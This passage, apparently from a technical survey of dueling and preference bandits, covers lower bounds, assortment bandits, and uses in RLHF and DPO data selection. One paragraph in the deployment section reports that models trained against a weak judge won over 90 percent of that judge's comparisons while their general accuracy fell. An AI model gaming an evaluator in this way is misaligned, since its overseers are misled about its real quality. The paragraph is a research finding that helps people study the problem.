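The same cancellation appears in Trace-the-Best, one of Saha and Gopalan's algorithms for identification. The learner keeps a current favourite and shows it with k − 1 new options for (2k/ε²) log(2K/δ) rounds. It then replaces the favourite if the option with the most wins has beaten it in more than a share 1/2 + ε/2 of the rounds that either of them won. The number of rounds per set has to grow with k because the most frequent winner may win only one round in k. For 100 options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs:

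| Set size | Sets | Rounds per set | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 3,318 | 328,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 16,588 | 182,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 165,880 | 166,000 |

Trace-the-Best has log(K/δ) in its bound where the lower bound has log(1/δ). Halving-Battle, an algorithm from the same paper, removes this difference if the learner may also show sets smaller than k. It repeatedly drops the options that win less often than the median of their set. The knockout tournament of Falahatgar and colleagues had already achieved a bound of the same order using only duels.

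### Why no algorithm can do better

The calculation above explains the result but doesn't prove it, because a clever learner might choose its sets in some unexpected way. Saha and Gopalan rule this out with a change-of-measure argument, which compares one set of weights with others that would produce almost the same winners:

1. Give option 1 the weight 1/2 + ε and every other option the weight 1/2 − ε. Option 1 then beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + ε, and it is the only answer the proof accepts.
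2. For each other option a, construct an alternative that multiplies a's weight by R², where R = (1/2 + ε)/(1/2 − ε), and leaves the other weights alone. Now a beats option 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, so a is the only acceptable answer.
3. A learner with error probability at most δ has to name option 1 in the original problem and a in the alternative. Its results must therefore provide at least log(1/(2.4δ)) units of evidence on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.
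4. Only rounds that show a provide any of this evidence, and each provides at most (R − 1/R)²/k.
5. A single round can count towards at most k of the alternatives, so its evidence about all of them adds up to at most (R − 1/R)², which is at most 256ε². Since there are K − 1 alternatives, the learner needs at least (K − 1) log(1/(2.4δ))/(256ε²) rounds.

The set size cancels in the last step. The constant is very loose, but the order matches what the algorithms achieve.

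To bound regret, Saha and Gopalan use similar alternatives, and the learner needs about log T units of evidence against each. Suppose the best option has weight 1 and all the others have weight w. In a set of k, each inferior option adds (1 − w)/k to the average shortfall in weight and supplies at most (1 − w)²/(kw) units of evidence. Both amounts are proportional to 1/k, so each unit of evidence adds at least w/(1 − w) to the regret, whatever the set size. The total regret is therefore at least about (K − 1) × w/(1 − w) × log T for long runs.

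### Unequal weights and other choice models

Both proofs use rivals that are equally good, and the worst case arises when they are also nearly as good as the best option. Larger sets can save more when most options are much weaker. Suppose again that the best option has weight 1 and the others have weight w, and that the learner already includes the best option in every set. It uses rank breaking, so a round helps to compare the best option with some rival only if one of the two wins. Compared with dueling each rival separately, collecting the same number of useful results takes fewer rounds by a factor of

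(k − 1)(1 + w)/(1 + (k − 1)w).

| Weight of each rival | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 50 |

Weak rivals rarely win, so they barely affect the comparison between the best option and any one of them. The saving is greatest when the rivals are weak, but the learner has little need for it then, because a rival with a weight of 0.01 loses nearly every duel anyway. The learner also has to find a strong option first, because a set of only equally weak options is no easier than a set of equally strong ones.

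Bounds that depend on the actual weights can reflect such differences. Saha and Gopalan describe a 2018 algorithm by Chen, Li and Mao that uses winner feedback to find exactly the top few options. Its bound depends on the particular weights rather than a tolerance ε, so it doesn't conflict with a limit for the hardest weights at each ε.

The limit also depends on Plackett–Luce. Under the pairwise-subset model, larger sets don't help at all. The winner of each set is decided by a duel between two options drawn at random from it, so a learner limited to duels could draw the pair itself. Its average regret would be the same, and it would also know which option lost.

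In other models, larger sets can greatly speed up learning. Suppose there is a generalized Condorcet winner, and in every set of k it wins more often than any other option by at least h. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of an entire estimated distribution at once. It implies that 8 log(2/δ)/h² rounds, regardless of k, are enough to identify the winner in a set with error probability δ. A tournament that carries each winner forward needs about K/k sets, so if h stays fixed, the total number of rounds falls almost in proportion to the set size.

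The example from Agarwal and colleagues shows how much larger sets can help. The best option wins any set with probability 0.51, and the others share the rest equally. In a duel, the best option leads by 0.51 to 0.49, and detecting this lead takes around 18,400 duels by the earlier rule of thumb. In a set of ten, it leads each of the others by 0.51 to 0.054, and about 140 rounds are enough. Under Plackett–Luce with nearly equal weights, the lead shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, which removes the advantage of larger sets.

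### Seeing more than the winner

Top-m feedback speeds up learning even under Plackett–Luce, and a larger set helps only by allowing a larger m. Each place in the ranking shows which option won among those that remained, so the evidence from the m places adds up. Saha and Gopalan show that the lower bound for identification falls to order (K/(mε²)) log(1/δ), and that adapted versions of their algorithms reach it up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound on regret also falls by a factor of m, which matches MaxMin-UCB's bound of order (K/m) log T.

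A learner may also see the result of a separate duel between every pair in the set, as Brost and colleagues assume and Sui and colleagues allow. A set of ten then gives 45 results per round. A full ranking of ten also implies 45 pairwise results, but they depend on one another and carry less information. For equally good options, the earlier calculation gives these totals:

| Feedback in one round | Information, summed over the options |
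|---|---|
| One duel | 0.50 |
| Winner of ten | 0.90 |
| Top five of ten, in order | 4.35 |
| Full ranking of ten | 7.07 |
| Independent duels between all pairs of ten | 22.50 |

All-pairs feedback also reduces the regret per result. If the best option duels one rival, the average regret for that result is half the rival's gap. If the learner shows the best option with nine rivals that all have this same gap and sees every pair, the average regret for the round is nine tenths of the gap, but the round provides nine results against the best option, so the regret per result is a tenth of the gap. Winner feedback doesn't give this reduction, because the round provides only one result for all nine rivals.

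Richer feedback is still needed when options are described by features. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, study options whose log-weights are weighted sums of d features. Each round brings a new context, and the learner chooses a set of options and sees a full ranking of them. At the end, it recommends one option for each context. With k options in every set, their bound on the average shortfall in score after T rounds is of order d/√(kT), up to logarithmic factors. The number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore proportional to 1/k, in line with the gain from ranking feedback without features.

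The M-AUPO algorithm starts with the pair whose comparison should be most informative. It then repeatedly adds the option that most increases the average uncertainty over the set, stopping at k options or when every further addition would lower that average. This avoids searching through all possible sets, but the learner may show fewer than k options, and the bound depends on the set sizes it actually uses.

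Earlier bounds for ranking feedback got worse as the sets grew, by factors of k² or k³. This was a weakness of the bounds rather than the feedback, because a learner can always ignore part of a ranking. Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d/(k√T), which is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √k, so larger sets may help more than M-AUPO's guarantee implies.

### Assortments

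In assortment bandits, a shop learns which k or fewer of its K products to offer. It sees only what each customer buys, which resembles winner feedback. Here too, the usual regret rate doesn't improve with assortment size. *MNL-Bandit* (2017) gives an algorithm with regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of order √(KT/k). The gap between these bounds left open whether larger assortments might help. Chen and Wang settled this in *A Note on a Tight Lower Bound for MNL-Bandit Assortment Selection Models* (2017) by raising the lower bound to √(KT), which *MNL-Bandit* reports applies when k is less than K/4. Their proof compares assortments that differ by one product, whereas the usual argument compares an assortment with an empty one.

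Larger assortments do reduce regret in one case with features. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) writes the expected revenue from an assortment S as

Σ ρ(i) e^(θ·x(i)) / (1 + Σ e^(θ·x(i))),

where both sums run over the products in S, ρ(i) is the revenue from product i, and the 1 is the weight of buying nothing. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Multinomial Logistic Bandit*, prove that if every product earns the same amount, the best achievable regret is of order d√(T/k), up to logarithmic factors. If the amounts differ, the order is d√T and Lee and Oh find no gain from a larger assortment.

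The gain with equal revenues comes from the shop's objective, not from faster learning. Suppose each product is as attractive as buying nothing. The shop then makes a sale with probability 2/3 if it offers two products and 10/11 if it offers ten. If it instead offers products that are each only 90 percent as attractive, it loses 0.024 sales per customer with two products but only 0.009 with ten, because nearly everyone still buys something when there are ten.

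Larger sets can even slow learning. If the products are very similar, the main evidence about how attractive they are comes from customers who buy nothing, and the share of such customers falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. The estimates become less precise by a factor of √k, but an error of a given size reduces sales by only 1/k as much, which gives the net improvement of √k. When prices differ, mistakes stay expensive even if everyone buys something, because it still matters which product each customer buys.

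Other assumptions change the role of the set size again:

- **No limit on the assortment.** The policy in *An Optimal Policy for Dynamic Assortment Planning Under Uncapacitated Multinomial Logit Models* (2018) searches over revenue levels, each of which determines an assortment. Its regret bound for each stage doesn't depend on the number of products, because the shop has to find only one number.
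- **Position on the page.** In *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026), a product's weight also depends on where the shop places it. If the position multiplies the weight by a known factor, regret is still of order √(KT). If each product can respond differently to each position, there are kK weights to learn, and the best possible order rises to √(kKT).
- **A taste for variety.** With equal revenues, the ordinary model makes the k most attractive products the best assortment. This is no longer true in *Diversified Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandits* (2026), where variety also affects what customers choose. Finding the best assortment can then require checking every set of k, even for a shop that knows all the weights.

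### When a set is worth the sum of its rewards

All the results for winner feedback so far assume fixed Plackett–Luce weights. *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi and Papini, 2026) lets them change. An adversary chooses in advance a reward between 0 and 1 for each option in each round. The learner shows exactly k distinct options per round and earns the sum of their rewards. Each shown option wins with probability equal to its share of that sum, so the rewards also serve as the weights. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed set of k options over the whole run.

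Two standard versions of this problem have no winner. In the semi-bandit version the learner sees the reward of each option it shows, and in the full-bandit version it sees only the total. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini add the winner's identity to the total, and the resulting rate lies between the two:

| Feedback | Order of regret | 20 options, sets of 4, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of each shown option | √(kKT) | 8,900 |
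| Winner and total | k√(KT) | 17,900 |
| Reward of one shown option, drawn at random | k√(KT) | 17,900 |
| Total only | k^(3/2) √(KT) | 35,800 |
| Winner and the winner's reward | T | proportional to T |

The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

The winner helps because it lets the learner divide the total among the options. The learner credits the whole total to the winner and nothing to the others. Suppose the four options shown have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 2. The first wins with probability 0.4 and then receives a credit of 2, so its average credit is 0.8, which is exactly its reward. As in EXP3, the learner then divides each credit by the probability π(i) of including that option:

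estimated reward of i = total/π(i) if i wins, and 0 otherwise.

These estimates are correct on average but noisy, because a single credit can be as large as k while no reward exceeds 1. The noise term in the proof is at most kK, compared with K when the learner sees every reward, which adds a factor of √k to the regret. The algorithm raises the inclusion probabilities of options with high estimates and shows a random set in a small share of rounds to keep π(i) from becoming too small. Its regret is at most 2k√(2KT log(K/k)), or about 64,000 in the table's example. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini also prove a lower bound of k√(KT)/1728, so no algorithm can improve the order of this upper bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

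Without the total, regret can grow in proportion to T, even if the learner sees the winner's reward. The proof constructs two situations that produce the same feedback but have different best sets. With six options and sets of three, the first situation has three kinds of round:

| Share of rounds | Option 1 | Option 2 | Options 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 0 | 1 | one of them, at random, has 1 |
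| 2/9 | 1 | 0 | all have 0 |
| 3/9 | 1 | 0 | all have 1 |

The second situation swaps the rewards of options 1 and 2, so option 1's average reward is 5/9 in the first situation and 4/9 in the second.

Suppose the learner shows option 1 with two of options 3 to 6. In the first situation, option 1 wins with a reward of 1 in every round of the second kind and a third of those of the third kind, or 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3 of all rounds. In the second situation, it has a reward only in rounds of the first kind. It has no competition in half of these and always wins, and in the other half it faces one equal rival and wins half the time, so it again wins with a reward of 1 in 4/9 × 3/4 = 1/3 of all rounds. The two shares match because option 1 has a reward more often in the first situation but also faces more competition when it does. The other possible observations are also equally likely in both situations,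 and the same holds for every other set of three.

To make the difference matter, Cesa-Bianchi and Papini replace three quarters of the rounds with ones in which only two of the common options, say 3 and 4, have a reward of 1. The best set then consists of 3, 4 and the better of options 1 and 2. Averaged over the two situations, any set falls short of the best one by at least 1/72 per round, so the regret is at least T/72 in one of them. A learner that saw the total reward could tell the two situations apart, because the total for options 1, 3 and 4 sometimes reaches 3 in the first situation but never in the second.

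A random option's reward is more useful than the winner's because a random draw reveals each option's reward equally often, whatever the others earn. A winner's reward is more likely to be seen when its competitors do badly. With fixed weights, independence of irrelevant alternatives makes this bias harmless. The per-round loss in the general construction shrinks towards zero as K becomes much larger than k², so the linear lower bound is weakest for small sets drawn from large collections.

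In simulations with ten options, sets of four and 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than T under each of the first four kinds of feedback in the table of rates. The kinds of feedback mostly ranked as predicted, although the algorithm that received a random option's reward did slightly better than the one that received the winner and the total. With 20 options, the differences between kinds of feedback widened as the sets grew.

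Regret depends on the learner's goal as well as its feedback. If a set is worth only the winner's expected reward, adding a mediocre option can lower the set's value by taking wins from a better one. Seeing the winner and the total is then no longer enough, and regret can again be proportional to T. If the learner sees the winner's reward instead, it can treat every possible set as a separate option in an ordinary bandit, with regret of at most 8√(MT), where M is the number of sets. For 20 options and a million rounds, this bound is about 557,000 with sets of four and 3.4 million with sets of ten. The latter is more than the largest regret possible.

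Cesa-Bianchi and Papini prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth, with a lower bound of order √((K/(2k))^k T). They cite a similar lower bound by Han and co-authors, of order √((K/k)^k T), for assortments in which an adversary changes the products' weights. That bound holds even if every sale earns the same amount.

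## Applications and the constraints of deployment

Nearly all the experiments described so far drew the winner of each duel from a fixed preference matrix. Tests with people are rarer, and in search they mostly concern how to compare two rankings, not which algorithm should choose the pairs.

### Search engines and physical devices

arXiv and Airbnb ran their interleaving tests on real users, but the studies that compare RUCB, RMED and competing algorithms simulated the duels.

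Multileaving extends interleaving to lists merged from several rankings. Sui and colleagues suggest it as a practical way to run a duel over a set, although their experiments were simulations. They also mention medical treatment, where a patient may find it easier to compare several treatments at once. Each treatment in the set can do harm, which is a reason to sum the regret over the set instead of averaging it.

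Comparisons are slow on physical devices because a person has to try both options. In 2020, Tucker and co-authors tuned the gait of an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs, by asking which way of walking the wearer preferred. A gait has several adjustable settings, such as step length, so the options form a continuous space. A wearer can try only a few before getting tired.

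### Training language models from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show a rater two replies to the same prompt and record which one the rater prefers. They fit a reward model, a neural network that scores replies, so that its scores predict the rater's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

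Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It gives a reply y the score

β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the reply's probabilities under the current model and a fixed reference copy, and β is a constant. Training adjusts the current model until these scores fit the recorded choices.

Learning from raters' choices between replies to a prompt is a contextual dueling bandit problem if the comparisons arrive during training. The prompt is the context, the candidate replies are the options, and the rater's choice is the result of the duel. The replies are new for each prompt, so a table of past wins for each pair doesn't help, and the learner has to rely on a score function.

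Standard training compares replies that the model generates at random. A bandit approach also chooses what to compare. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes methods that choose which prompts to ask about from methods that train the model to generate more unusual replies, mostly by adding a bonus to a DPO-style objective.

### How many comparisons a good choice saves

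In 2024, Dwaracherla and co-authors found that choosing uncertain pairs could considerably improve a reward model, but they left the language model unchanged. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates both models. Its nine-billion-parameter language model writes 16 replies to each prompt. The learner picks two, and a simulated rater names the winner. The rater is a larger model that learned from real human choices, so no person judged these replies.

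The learner uses 100 small networks that each estimate the winning probabilities for every pair of replies, and it chooses the pair for which their estimates differ most. Suppose every network gives the first reply in one pair a 50 percent chance of winning, while for another pair half the networks estimate 20 percent and half estimate 80 percent. The average estimate is 50 percent for both pairs, but only the second pair's result would be evidence for some networks' estimates over others'.

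With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training with 200,000. In offline training, the original model writes all the replies and training starts only after the last choice. The tenfold reduction therefore reflects both continual updates and better pairs. Asghari and colleagues also tested continual updates with random pairs, but they only plot the result and don't state how many fewer choices their method needed by comparison. Their projection of a 1,000-fold reduction at a million choices extends the offline curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as they tested.

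Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, do measure the saving over random pairs. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models write a reply, a selection rule picks two, and another language model acts as the judge. Melikidze and colleagues then use the resulting data to fine-tune a model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The gains in benchmark score over the starting model were:

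| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain result | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Highest and lowest random draws | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest optimistic difference | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Same large and small model every time | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. Double Thompson Sampling did worse than random pairs in both columns, even though it found good replies as intended. It often compared two strong replies, and the fine-tuned model learned little from the small differences between them. The fourth and fifth rules pair a reply that is probably good with one that is probably bad. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones, a reduction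 of at least five sixths. For the reward model, the reduction was only about a third.

The last rule needs no judge because it assumes the larger model's reply is better. It gave the best fine-tuned model but did badly for the reward model and with two alternatives to DPO. All these savings are measured only in comparisons. Generating 30 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so selection is useful mainly where judging replies takes more resources than generating them.

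*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such saving. The researchers trained models of up to seven billion parameters with an online version of DPO and tested one selection method, which picks the prompts on which the model's replies are least predictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in DPO scores. Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did help one small model that was prone to collapse. With one of the judges, random pairs lowered that model's general benchmark accuracy by almost 10 points on average, while selected pairs left it about the same.

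Both this method and the successful rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* look for large differences between replies, so the different results may be due to the candidates. Thirty models produce replies of very uneven quality, while one model's replies to the same prompt are usually more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways too.

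### Choosing instructions by duels

Preference training is only one use of bandits with language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists ten parts of a language model system where bandit algorithms might make decisions, including choosing instructions. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* uses duels to choose among whole models.

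*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses Double Thompson Sampling to find good instructions for a task when no correct answers are available to check against. A model answers the same question under two instructions, and a judge model picks the better answer. Occasionally, the method adds a reworded version of the leading instruction to the candidates.

Among methods that use no correct answers, the one Wu and colleagues tested had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On four question-answering tasks, it found better instructions sooner than RUCB or random duels. Wu and colleagues plot this result but don't state how many duels the method saved.

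The judge's accuracy limited what the algorithm could achieve. In one test, the learner found the best of 20 instructions by the fourth round when the judge was perfect. With a language model as the judge, the learner's leading instruction reached about second place on two tasks but stayed between sixth and eighth on a geometry task. When two answers to a geometry question differed, this judge picked the right one only slightly more often than chance. A stronger judge model did much better.

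### Where the bandit model fits loosely

A developer who pays for each comparison usually wants to identify the best option rather than minimize regret. Even that goal only approximates the developer's real one, which is to collect data that will train a good model, not to find the best reply to each prompt. Double Thompson Sampling's poor results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* show how much these goals can differ.

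The winner can also be decided by ratings instead of a direct comparison. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the judge scores each reply separately on four qualities, and the reply with the higher average wins. The selection rules then learn only from which reply won, although the scores were available.

Raters are inconsistent too. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites an RLHF study in which raters agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. If every comparison were equally clear, each rater would pick the commonly preferred reply about 84 percent of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Independent mistakes of this kind shrink the gaps between options but keep their order, whereas a bias that all raters share, such as a preference for longer replies, can reverse it.

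Oh and colleagues found an extreme case of a misleading judge. Models they trained with a weak judge often won more than 90 percent of that judge's comparisons, but their accuracy on general benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10 points. A learner can therefore have low regret as measured by the judge and still produce a worse model.

### Batched, delayed and corrupted results

A deployed system often has to choose many duels before it sees any of their results. Asghari and colleagues, for example, update their models after every 64 choices. When there is a Condorcet winner, about log T batches are enough for logarithmic regret.

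One common schedule doubles the batch size each time, so 20 batches cover a million duels. When a batch ends, it contains just over half of all the duels so far. A learner can therefore discard its old records after each batch, as one of the algorithms in *Replicable Dueling Bandits* does, and its regret increases by only a constant factor.

Results may also arrive late or be false. In *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, options have d features and an adversary may reverse up to C results. The regret is of order

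d(√T + C + D),

up to logarithmic factors. D is the average delay in rounds if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary controls them. With a million rounds, 25 reversed results and a total adversarial delay of 10,000 rounds, the terms in brackets are 1,000, 25 and 100. Delay and corruption together then raise the bound by an eighth.

The harms from delayed and false results could have multiplied, because a false result does more damage when few others have arrived. The algorithm avoids this by calculating the uncertainty of each comparison from the options shown in all past duels, including those whose results are still pending, so it doesn't keep repeating a comparison while waiting for the result.

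It also gives less weight to unusual comparisons, where one false result could distort the estimates most. A duel with uncertainty u gets the weight min(1, α/u), where α = √d/(C + D) and d is the number of features. With ten features and C + D = 125, a duel with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.25. The operator must estimate C + D in advance to set α.

The bound also covers features that become visible only after the choice, such as the temperature of a delivered meal, provided the algorithm can learn to predict them quickly enough. The lower bound shows that most of the extra regret is unavoidable without such features, although a gap of √d remains for adversarial delays. In simulations with ten options, the algorithm generally had lower regret than earlier methods.

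### Staying close to a trusted baseline

A company that replaces a working system may not want to show its users many poor options while the new one learns. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) limit how far the learner can fall behind a trusted baseline. They score each option by its chance of beating the best one, and count only the better option in each duel. At every point, the learner's total score must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total.

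Let B be the baseline in the running example, with a score of 0.40 against A, and let α = 0.05. The required total rises by 0.38 per round. A duel between C and D adds only C's score of 0.33, so the learner can't begin with it. A duel between B and D adds 0.40, a surplus of 0.02. After three such duels, the learner has enough surplus for one between C and D.

In practice, the learner doesn't know the scores of the options it is testing. Algorithms for ordinary bandits estimate the total reward of their choices and play the baseline when that total might be too low. Neither step works well for dueling bandits, because duels reveal only differences in utility and dueling the baseline against itself gives no information. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee show that copying the usual safety test can make regret grow in proportion to T.

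The MaxInP-BC algorithm adapts Maximum-Informative-Pair. The learner first proposes two promising options and calculates an upper limit, c, on their average shortfall in utility. The better option's score is then at least 1/2 − c/4. If the total score would stay high enough even at this minimum, the learner shows the pair. Otherwise, it duels the baseline against the promising option that would provide the most information. Any duel with the baseline is safe under this constraint, though a poor opponent still adds regret.

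Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

κd√T + Γκ²d²/(α²s²).

κ is again 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve, Γ is the largest possible utility gap between the best option and the baseline, and s is the baseline's lowest possible score. The second term, which accounts for the extra regret from caution, doesn't grow with T, but halving α makes it four times as large. With ten features, κ = 10, α = 0.05 and a baseline that always scores 0.40, this term is about 10 million, so the bound is not useful for a short run.

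The constraint increased regret far less in simulations. With 50 options, ten features and 10,000 rounds, MaxInP-BC had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained algorithm and met the constraint throughout. The unconstrained algorithm stayed below the required level for roughly the first 100 rounds. With α = 0.02, a second algorithm, for general score functions, had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart. These experiments used tuned settings that the safety proofs don't cover.

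### Repeating the experiment

Each result affects the learner's later choices, so two runs with the same preferences can soon start comparing different pairs. This makes an experiment hard to audit or reproduce. In October 2026, Deb, Saha and colleagues required two runs to choose the same pair in every round with probability at least 1 − ρ. The runs share a random seed for the algorithm's own choices, but each gets fresh results from its users.

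The main tool is rounding. Both runs use their shared seed to position a grid, then round their estimated win rates to it. Suppose the runs estimate 0.612 and 0.618, and the grid spacing is 0.06. The rounded values differ only if a boundary falls between the estimates, which happens with probability 0.006/0.06, or 10 percent.

To make disagreement half as likely, the learner has to halve the difference between the estimates, which takes about four times as many duels. This is why the regret grows with 1/ρ². All of the roughly K log T estimates in a run must also agree, so each can have only a small share of ρ, which adds a factor of K². Under strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, the regret is of order

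(K²/ρ²) × Σ 1/gap,

up to logarithmic factors. For four options and ρ = 0.2, the factor in front of the sum is 400. Under relaxed transitivity, the known algorithm has a factor of γ⁸K⁴/ρ². For options with d features, the bound for Maximum-Informative-Pair grows by a factor of about d²/ρ. No one has proved that replicability requires the extra factors of K.

One experiment used a language model to summarise Wikipedia articles in six styles and a second copy, playing a humanities student, to judge the summaries. With ρ = 0.25 and 30,000 rounds, 79.5 percent of paired runs made the same comparisons throughout. The share was 29 percent for a batched version without rounding and zero for Beat-the-Mean.

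An operator who only needs both runs to produce the same winner may not need this much agreement. Two runs of Beat-the-Mean can compare different pairs and still end with the same option.
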